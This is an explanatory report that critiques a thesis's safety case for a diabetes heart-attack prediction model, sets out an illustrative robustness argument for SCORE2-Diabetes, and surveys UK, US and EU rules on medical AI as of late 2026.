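The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. It is more informative than accuracy here because a program that returned "no" for everyone would be about 90% accurate, but would detect no heart attacks and have an F1 score of 0.

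### How credible are the results?

These results are far better than those of any cardiovascular score tested on people with diabetes. Those scores mostly have C-statistics between 0.6 and 0.7. An accuracy of 0.9948 means the model misclassified about 72 of the 13,815 test patients. Even if every error were a missed heart attack, the model would have detected about 95% of heart attacks with no false alarms, and its C-statistic would have to be above 0.9.

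The definition of the outcome may explain part of this. One group's data end at a heart attack and the other's at an ordinary visit, so the model may have learned to recognise signs of an imminent event, or differences in how clinics record such patients. Either would be easier than predicting heart attacks years ahead.

The reported accuracy and F1 score are also inconsistent with each other if 10% of the test patients had a heart attack. That would be about 1,382 patients, and 72 errors would give an F1 score between 0.973 and 0.975. The reported F1 score of 0.9556 would fit a test set in which about 6% had a heart attack. The test set may have had a different composition, or one of the figures may be wrong. A table of true and false positives and negatives would settle the question, but the thesis reports only accuracy and F1. Ozturk lists the lack of sensitivity and specificity figures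 as a limitation.

The predictors that the model relies on are another reason for caution. Ozturk examined them with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each predictor contributes to a prediction. Blood sodium, diastolic blood pressure and albumin had the most influence, while sex, ethnicity and age had no strong effect, although age is normally one of the strongest predictors of a heart attack. In a later chapter, Ozturk nevertheless names age among the most influential predictors and says that these predictors agree with clinical knowledge. In the related York study of missing data, which used a different Bradford dataset, BMI and triglycerides ranked highest. Ozturk accepts that the importance of predictors can change with the dataset, which suggests that the model may depend on features of the dataset used to develop it.

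### From hazards to requirements and barriers

Ozturk identified hazards using SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which relies on guidewords, as does the Hazop analysis of the Bradford hypertension model. His table uses one guideword, "incorrect", and lists two hazards. A GP may wrongly class a patient as high-risk because of a false positive, or as low-risk because of a false negative. The table doesn't cover late or missing results.

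He then listed ten possible causes (C1 to C10), including overfitting, poor data quality, badly handled missing values, an unsuitable decision threshold and changes in patients over time. None concerns using the model in another city or country. He derived 11 requirements (R0 to R10) from these causes.

These requirements mostly specify procedures for developers to follow. R7, for example, says that optimisation and validation "shall be applied to reduce the risk of overfitting and poor generalisation". No requirement sets a minimum sensitivity or limits how much performance may fall in a different group of patients. A developer could therefore follow every procedure and still produce a model that performs badly. AMLAS avoids this by asking for requirements that the model can be tested against.

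R5 requires the choice of decision threshold to account for the clinical consequences of each kind of error. Ozturk kept the standard threshold of 0.5, which he says gave the best performance. If the predicted probabilities are correct, this threshold treats a false alarm and a missed heart attack as equally harmful, although he describes missed cases as more critical. If class weights make the two groups count equally, a patient with a 10% chance of being a heart-attack case gets a prediction of 50%. This effectively lowers the threshold, but the prediction can no longer be used as a probability unless a later step corrects it.

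Ozturk next arranged the causes and controls in a bow-tie diagram. The top event, the moment when control of the hazard is lost, is at the centre. In this case, it is a wrong classification. Threats are on the left, with preventive barriers between them and the top event. Consequences are on the right, separated from the top event by mitigative barriers that limit the harm. Most of the preventive barriers are steps in data preparation and training. The mitigative barriers are the SHAP explanations, the GP's review and the GP's final decision.

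### Following data drift through the argument

Data drift is the only one of the ten causes that concerns a difference between the development patients and later ones. The thesis deals with it in these steps:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard cause C9 | Patients' characteristics change over time, so the model deteriorates and misses high-risk patients |
| Requirement R10 | The development data must have a clear time boundary |
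| Preventive barrier PB3 | A time cut-off and a recorded version of the dataset |
| Action taken | The dataset includes records up to the end of 2024 |

The labels make the reasoning easy to follow, and the recorded cut-off lets later users see which period the data describe. But recording the cut-off doesn't control the hazard, because it doesn't change the model's predictions. If new treatments or earlier diagnosis had changed patients' risk by 2030, a model trained on data up to 2024 would be just as wrong with the cut-off recorded as without it.

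The GSN diagram provides no further evidence. It has goals for the relevance of the data, missing values and clinical codes, but none for change over time. The closest goal is G4.4, that the barriers are appropriate. Its evidence is the bow-tie diagram, which lists the cut-off as a barrier but includes no test of whether the cut-off works.

Ozturk acknowledges much of this. He writes that the cut-off gives no continuous protection against drift and that the model would still need monitoring if anyone used it beyond the thesis. He also concludes from his bow-tie analysis that, without monitoring or recalibration, the system remains vulnerable to missed cases. In the main diagram, however, he still claims that the risk of all identified hazards has been mitigated.

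### What the main claims rest on

The GSN diagram has four modules, with nearly the same names as the first four stages of AMLAS. It has no module for verification, where an independent team would test robustness, and none for deployment.

The top goal, G1.1, claims that the model is acceptably safe to use for managing heart attack risk in patients with type 2 diabetes. A justification defines "acceptably safe" by reference to regulations and the local healthcare setting's risk management process, but gives no acceptable rate of missed heart attacks. Hawkins and colleagues call for explicit criteria, which a team could take from the performance of the existing system, from standards or from the views of experts and users. G1.1 also doesn't mention Bradford, so read literally it covers patients with type 2 diabetes anywhere.

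In G3.2, Ozturk claims that the dataset represents the problem of classifying heart-attack risk in type 2 diabetes. The evidence is that the secure NHS data warehouse kept the records consistent, anonymous and protected. This is good reason to trust how the data were stored, but it doesn't show which patients they represent. Ozturk classes 42% of the patients as Asian Indian or Asian Pakistani, which limits how well the data represent populations with a different ethnic mix. Ozturk also removed patients without regular yearly records, so the data may underrepresent people who miss appointments, whose diabetes may be harder to control.

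Some of the published averages also need explaining. The mean blood pressure is 116/93 mmHg, and the gap between the two readings is unusually small. Mean creatinine is 161. In the usual units, that would give a man of average age in this group an eGFR of about 42, which suggests substantial kidney disease. Mean potassium is 5.5, above the normal range of most laboratories. These values may come from unit errors, extreme readings or the selection of patients. Until someone finds the reason, it's hard to say which population the dataset represents, even within Bradford.

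G4.3 is the claim that the choice of algorithm is appropriate for sufficient performance. The evidence is that the ensemble had the best results on the test data. This supports choosing the ensemble over its four component models, at least for these patients, but it doesn't show that the performance is sufficient, because no requirement defines sufficient performance. Ozturk also describes the ensemble as more robust because its results varied less between the methods of handling class imbalance. Those methods change how the model is trained, so stability across them is weak evidence that the model would be robust in a different population.

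G4.5 is the claim that the optimisation method meets the safety requirement, supported by cross-validation and nearest-neighbour imputation. Cross-validation can reveal overfitting, but all the data it uses here come from Bradford. Imputation lets the model accept incomplete records but does not show that its predictions for those patients are right. Ozturk cites the sharp falls in accuracy in the York missing-data study to support treating missing data as a safety issue. Those falls are also a reason to doubt that imputation alone makes such a model robust.

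The safety case's claim of robustness rests mainly on cross-validation, imputation and ensembling, all done using one city's records. Ozturk leaves external validation to future work and calls it critical for assessing whether the model generalises.

### Tests announced and tests reported

The introduction to the thesis's sixth chapter lists three parts of the evaluation: validation on held-out data, prospective testing on future patients, and stress tests for special scenarios such as missing data or sudden changes in patients' health. The evaluation section reports no prospective or stress tests. Instead, it explains how each element of the GSN diagram relates to the earlier chapters. The held-out results are those in the table above, and the only missing-data results come from the other dataset.

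The omission matters because these tests could have shown the safety case to be wrong. Their stated purpose was to check how the model and its barriers behave when something goes wrong. The evaluation doesn't check this, and mostly confirms that each goal has an entry beneath it.

In 2022, researchers from Imperial College London and York published a more testable safety argument for the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. They defined four hazardous kinds of treatment decision and counted how often the system and human doctors made each one. The system made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors for three of the four kinds, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the system's training to penalise such decisions,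 and the new version was safer.

For each hazard in this case, the analysis reported a result that could have counted against the system. But the patients' records may have omitted good reasons for some of the doctors' decisions, and the data came from a single American hospital. The analysis is therefore a better example of how to test a safety requirement than of how to show robustness across health systems.

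### The defence of a limited scope

Ozturk's main defence is that he did not aim to show that the model was ready for clinical use. The thesis covers data management, model development, explanation and the structure of the argument, but not deployment, clinical workflow or doctors' behaviour. He asks readers to interpret its safety conclusions within those limits, and says the restriction to Bradford may hinder generalisation.

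This is a fair defence of the thesis as research on method, because few developers of clinical models link each hazard to a requirement and a design choice, and these links make the weak points easy to find. It is a weaker defence of the safety case, because the limits appear in the surrounding text, while G1.1 is the claim that the model is acceptably safe to use. Ozturk also concludes that the argument "justifies the potential use of the model in clinical environments". A hospital that received only the diagram would see a much broader claim than the one Ozturk defends.

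Ozturk's own analysis also shows that relying on the GP as a final check offers limited protection, because clinical review works better against false positives than against false negatives. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will have a heart attack. It correctly flags 90 of them, misses ten and wrongly flags 20 other patients. A GP who reviews the 110 flagged patients can correct the false alarms. The GP would have to reassess all 890 patients classed as low-risk to find the ten missed ones, and a low-risk result gives no particular reason to do so. Ozturk concludes that preventing missed cases therefore depends mainly on the model and its data.

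This asymmetry matters more when a model is used in a new population. If patients there have a higher risk than their records suggest, as low-income patients did in the Dutch test of SCORE2-Diabetes, most of the additional errors will be missed cases. The model's explanations may not help GPs catch them. Ozturk notes that a model can give an understandable explanation for a wrong answer, and a GP who sees normal values behind a low-risk result may believe the result.

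## What evidence would justify a robustness claim, and what do regulators ask for?

The health service from the earlier examples wants to use SCORE2-Diabetes to decide which patients to offer a statin. It has to convince a sceptical reader that a model built mostly on Scottish and English records will work for its own patients. The safety argument below is one way to do this. Its numerical limits are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them.

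### A claim narrow enough to test

The top goal of the Bradford safety case did not specify a place or a period. The health service could make a narrower claim about the low-risk version of SCORE2-Diabetes, calculated from the service's general-practice records. It could claim that, from January 2027 to December 2029, the model is accurate enough for deciding whom to offer a statin, using a ten-year risk threshold of 10%. The claim would cover people aged 40 to 69 with type 2 diabetes who have no cardiovascular disease and don't take a statin.

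Using the score at a hospital clinic, for patients aged 75, or to choose a newer diabetes drug would each require a new argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

A robustness claim also needs an assumption about change over time, because the patients in a ten-year test were assessed a decade before the patients the claim covers. If the test gives an O/E ratio of 1.05 and newer diabetes drugs have since cut the event rate by 12%, the ratio for current patients would be about 0.92. The service should state how large a change it has allowed for, so that readers can challenge it.

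### Deriving a limit from harm

Developers often choose a performance target without working out what an error would do to patients. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops with two manufacturers of medical machine-learning systems. One manufacturer required an AUC above 0.80 for its model, which identifies patients likely to need unplanned care. Neither manufacturer had explicitly derived its targets from the safety requirements of the wider system. SCORE2-Diabetes would fail an AUC target of 0.80 in every population where researchers have tested it, but a model that predicted half the true number of events could pass.

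For a treatment decision, the service can start by considering which patients an error would leave untreated. Suppose the true O/E ratio is 1.12, as it was for men from outside the Netherlands in the Dutch test. A man with a predicted risk of 9% then has a true risk of about 10.1%. That is above the service's 10% threshold for offering a statin, but he would not be offered one because his predicted risk is below it.

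The whole group's ratio of 1.12 may not hold for patients with a predicted risk of 9%, because the model could be accurate near the 10% threshold and wrong elsewhere. The service should therefore also check a calibration curve around 10%.

At a ratio of 1.12, the model misses everyone with a predicted risk between 8.9% and 10%. In the earlier example, 400 of the service's 3,900 patients had a predicted risk between 8.3% and 10%. If they are spread evenly over that range, and a statin would cut each patient's risk by a quarter, the consequences are as follows:

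| True O/E ratio | Predicted risks wrongly below the threshold | Patients missed | Preventable events among them in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9.5% to 10% | 114 | 2.9 |
| 1.10 | 9.1% to 10% | 218 | 5.7 |
| 1.12 | 8.9% to 10% | 257 | 6.8 |
| 1.20 | 8.3% to 10% | 400 | 11.0 |

If the service's doctors and patient representatives decide to accept no more than six such events, the O/E ratio can be at most about 1.10.

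Counting preventable events can overstate the harm. If the service chose 10% because a statin's benefit at that risk only just outweighs its side effects and cost, a patient with a true risk of 10.6% loses little by going without it. The total loss to the 257 missed patients is then equivalent to about 0.4 events. If the service chose 10% to limit spending, and patients below it would also benefit from a statin, the loss is closer to 6.8 events. These two reasons justify very different limits, so the argument has to include why the service chose the threshold.

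The limit should apply to the whole confidence interval, not only the estimate. With 3,900 patients, an estimated ratio of 1.05 would have an interval of about 0.96 to 1.15. The true ratio could be above the limit of 1.10, so the claim would be unproven, though not disproved. A perfectly calibrated model would need a test with about 1,040 events, or 10,400 patients, to have a 90% chance of an interval that ends below 1.10. To reach that number, the service would have to add records from neighbouring areas and show that the patients there are similar to its own.

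### The supporting claims

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Illustrative criterion | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records supply the right inputs | Staff check 500 patients' inputs against the original laboratory and clinic entries | Corrections change at most three treatment decisions | HbA1c is missing mainly in patients who miss appointments |
| Predictions are calibrated overall | External validation of the unchanged model in 10,400 patients | The 95% interval for the O/E ratio lies between 0.90 and 1.10 | The overall ratio is 1, but patients with a predicted risk of 9% have an observed risk of 12% |
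| Predictions are calibrated in each group | The same test by income, sex and ethnicity | The interval ends at or below 1.25 in every group | The ratio is 1.2 in the poorest fifth |
| The score misses few high-risk patients | Events among patients with a predicted risk below 10% | They make up at most a third of all events | Most of the missed events occur in patients with a family history of early heart disease |
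| The software withholds a score for unfamiliar inputs | 300 test records with impossible values, missing predictors or ages outside 40 to 69 | The software rejects all 300 | It reads an HbA1c of 6.7% as 6.7 mmol/mol and gives a risk |
| The service will notice a failure and stop | Yearly event counts and a rehearsal of the shutdown | A named doctor suspends the score if the interval for the O/E ratio lies wholly above 1 | Death records arrive two years late |

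The criteria for the two software and record checks allow for chance. Three changed decisions among 500 patients are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. If the software rejects all 300 test records, its failure rate on records like these is probably below 1%. This result provides little evidence about kinds of error missing from the test records.

The subgroup limit is looser because each group has fewer events. A fifth of the 10,400 patients would have about 208 events, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an interval of 0.88 to 1.14. If the poorest fifth had a ratio of 1.2, as in the Netherlands, the interval would be about 1.07 to 1.35 and the claim would fail. But a true ratio just under 1.25 could occasionally pass, and the score would then miss patients with a predicted risk of just over 8%. The service could collect more data and set a tighter limit for the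 groups it is most concerned about.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Even a perfect model would have roughly a one-in-three chance of failing in at least one of the five income groups. The service should therefore decide in advance how to respond to a single failure, such as by testing that group again or lowering its treatment threshold.

The criterion for missed patients mainly tests discrimination. The Dutch result, with 29% of events below the threshold, would pass, but the service could meet almost any limit by lowering the threshold and treating more people. A fairer test would compare the score with doctors' current choices, with the same number of patients offered statins under each.

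Monitoring can't make up for a weak test before the score comes into use, because the stopping rule works only for large errors. The service would probably detect a ratio of 1.5 in the first year, but might not detect one of 1.2 before the claim expires. Statins prescribed because of the score can also hide underprediction. Counting only the patients below the threshold reduces this problem, but if they have 29% of the 39 events expected each year, the service would have only about 11 expected events a year to work with. It would then take about a year and a half to distinguish even a ratio of 1.5 from chance.

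### Objections to safety cases

Safety engineers disagree about whether arguments like this make systems safer. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The best-known example of the problem is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that their work had become a paperwork exercise. Doctors could likewise assume that a risk score is reliable because it is familiar.

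One reply is to include counter-arguments in the safety case, as the last column of the table does. Since 2021, the GSN standard has included a way to draw a challenge to a goal or its evidence. For example, a reviewer could challenge the calibration goal because the event count leaves out heart attacks treated in another region. The service would then have to obtain those records or withdraw the claim.

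Another reply is independent review, since the person who writes a challenge shouldn't gain from the model's approval. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do its job properly. Reviewers also need the original data, enough time to analyse them and the power to refuse approval.

Critics also object when data are called "representative" without naming the target population. The Bradford safety case supports such a claim with evidence about how the NHS stored the data. Naming the population makes the claim testable, because the service can then compare ages, kidney function and incomes in the test data with those of its own patients. But a close match can't rule out a risk-relationship shift, and safety methods don't always make clear where to address one. Workshops held by Laher and colleagues produced no clear agreement on which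 AMLAS data requirements should cover distribution shift.

The third objection is that a diagram can present a process as if it were a result. For example, "The developers used cross-validation" describes a process and remains true however badly the model performs, whereas "The O/E ratio was 1.03, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.09" reports a result that could have failed the criterion. A reviewer can check each piece of evidence by asking what finding would have made the team reject the claim.

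These replies answer most of the objections in principle, but there is little direct evidence that writing a safety case prevents more harm than careful testing alone. The diagram is useful mainly because it helps people spot missing tests. A service with time for either a safety case or external validation, but not both, should do the external validation.

### What is binding in late 2026

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them in the US. The EU has a medical-device law and the AI Act. Researchers have also written three guidelines that cover prediction models: TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI and FUTURE-AI.

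None of them sets a maximum O/E ratio or a minimum C-statistic for a cardiovascular score.

| Rule or guideline | Status | Does it require a test in the population of use? |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | NHS bodies must have regard to it | No, but it requires a clinical safety case |
| DCB0160 | NHS bodies must have regard to it | Not explicitly, but it requires a local assessment of clinical risks |
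| UK medical-device regulations | Binding | Not at each site, but evidence must support the intended use |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Advisory | It recommends data that represent the intended patients |
| FDA change plans | Optional, but an authorised plan limits later changes | Only if the plan includes one |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applying to medical devices from August 2028 | No, though Article 10 requires data suited to the setting |
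| TRIPOD+AI | Advisory | No |
| PROBAST+AI | Advisory | No, but it assesses how well a study fits the intended use |
| FUTURE-AI | Advisory | It recommends one |

### The United Kingdom

NHS England describes the force of its two standards in different ways. It tells developers in *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* that compliance is "legally required", and its consultation page for the *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) calls both standards mandatory. Its supporting information is more precise, stating that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which generally means that they must consider them and need a good reason to depart from them.

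The law has allowed mandatory standards for public bodies since July 2025 and for IT suppliers since February 2026. The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and NHS England expects that future revisions will probably use these powers. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer may be an employee of the manufacturer, so appointing one doesn't provide the independent review that critics of safety cases want. Participants in 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, but said the standards lacked rules for AI and called for stronger monitoring after installation.

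Patient Safety Learning, in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), objected that the standards suit predictable software with fixed logic. This criticism applies less to SCORE2-Diabetes, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. Using a fixed score in a new place still creates a hazard, but a DCB0160 assessment could cover it without new rules for AI.

Software that counts as a medical device must also meet the UK's device regulations. Since June 2025, these have included stronger duties in Great Britain to monitor devices after sale. On 10 September 2026, the government published the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), in which an independent commission made 44 recommendations. The government accepted all of them on 6 October in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026),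 so further changes are coming.

The law firm Burges Salmon reports in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) that the response sets out policy without immediately changing the law, and that its ten priorities include stronger checks on devices already in use and fair outcomes for underserved groups. Gazeta News' *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026) reports that a draft implementation plan is due by the end of 2026 and the full plan by spring 2027. Arnold & Porter explain in *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) that a health bill would also allow a new licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself, but later regulations would have to supply the details.

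Two of the recommendations summarised in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* are directly relevant to moving a model to a new setting. One would introduce pre-agreed change plans. The other would have contracts divide responsibility, including for risk controls, between the manufacturer and the healthcare provider, which could settle who pays for a local test and who must act on a bad result. The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate AI devices. This phase will focus on monitoring devices in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

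### The United States

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, which covers AI-enabled devices from design to monitoring, recommends that manufacturers validate a device on data that represent its intended patients and report results for important subgroups. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to persuade the agency some other way. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves, so the FDA may not regulate every risk calculator.

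The US already has the change plans that the UK commission recommends. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change to a device, but under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises specified changes in advance. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

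Such a plan could suit local recalibration. A manufacturer might specify that it will update only the intercept, and only at a site where the 95% interval for the O/E ratio excludes 1, after a test with at least 400 local events. The plan would have to keep the device within its intended use. It couldn't, for example, turn a score for people without cardiovascular disease into one for people who have already had a heart attack.

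### The European Union

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. Manufacturers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. The article gives no figures and doesn't require a test at each new site.

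Articles 9 and 10 come closer to the worked argument. Article 9 requires manufacturers to test a system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Article 10 requires their data to reflect the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. A manufacturer selling a score in Romania would struggle to meet Article 10 with Dutch data alone, though it might still argue that a regional adjustment was enough.

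The EU delayed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law.

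Medical-device software belongs to the second group. The law firm Taylor Wessing says AI-enabled medical devices come under Article 6(1) and Section A of Annex I, and another firm, CMS, lists them among the products with the August 2028 date. Their previous date was 2 August 2027, according to a comparison by Cooley. The industry association MedTech Europe, in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), wanted the requirements to apply only through existing device law, but the EU didn't agree.

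The August 2028 date applies to devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, which includes most software that informs treatment decisions. It's less clear whether a fixed formula such as SCORE2-Diabetes is an AI system. Arnold & Porter report that MedTech Europe has raised a related concern about devices that combine rule-based and AI-based functions. Even if the formula doesn't count as AI, the medical-device regulation applies to software that uses it for a medical purpose.

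### Guidelines for researchers

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report. The items include where the data came from, how representative they are, and how the model performed in key subgroups. A study that tested a model only on a held-out set from one hospital could comply in full, but the health service would be able to see from the report how limited that evidence is.

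PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction model studies. An assessor rates the risk of bias separately from applicability, which is how well the patients, predictors and outcome match the assessor's question. The Hong Kong test of SCORE2-Diabetes might therefore have a low risk of bias but raise serious concerns about applicability for a service in Romania.

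FUTURE-AI (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, with 30 recommendations for trustworthy medical AI agreed by 117 experts. These include evaluating a tool on external data and showing that it is clinically valid in the local setting. The size of the test and the acceptable error are left to the people running it, so the health service would still have to derive both from the harm its patients could suffer.
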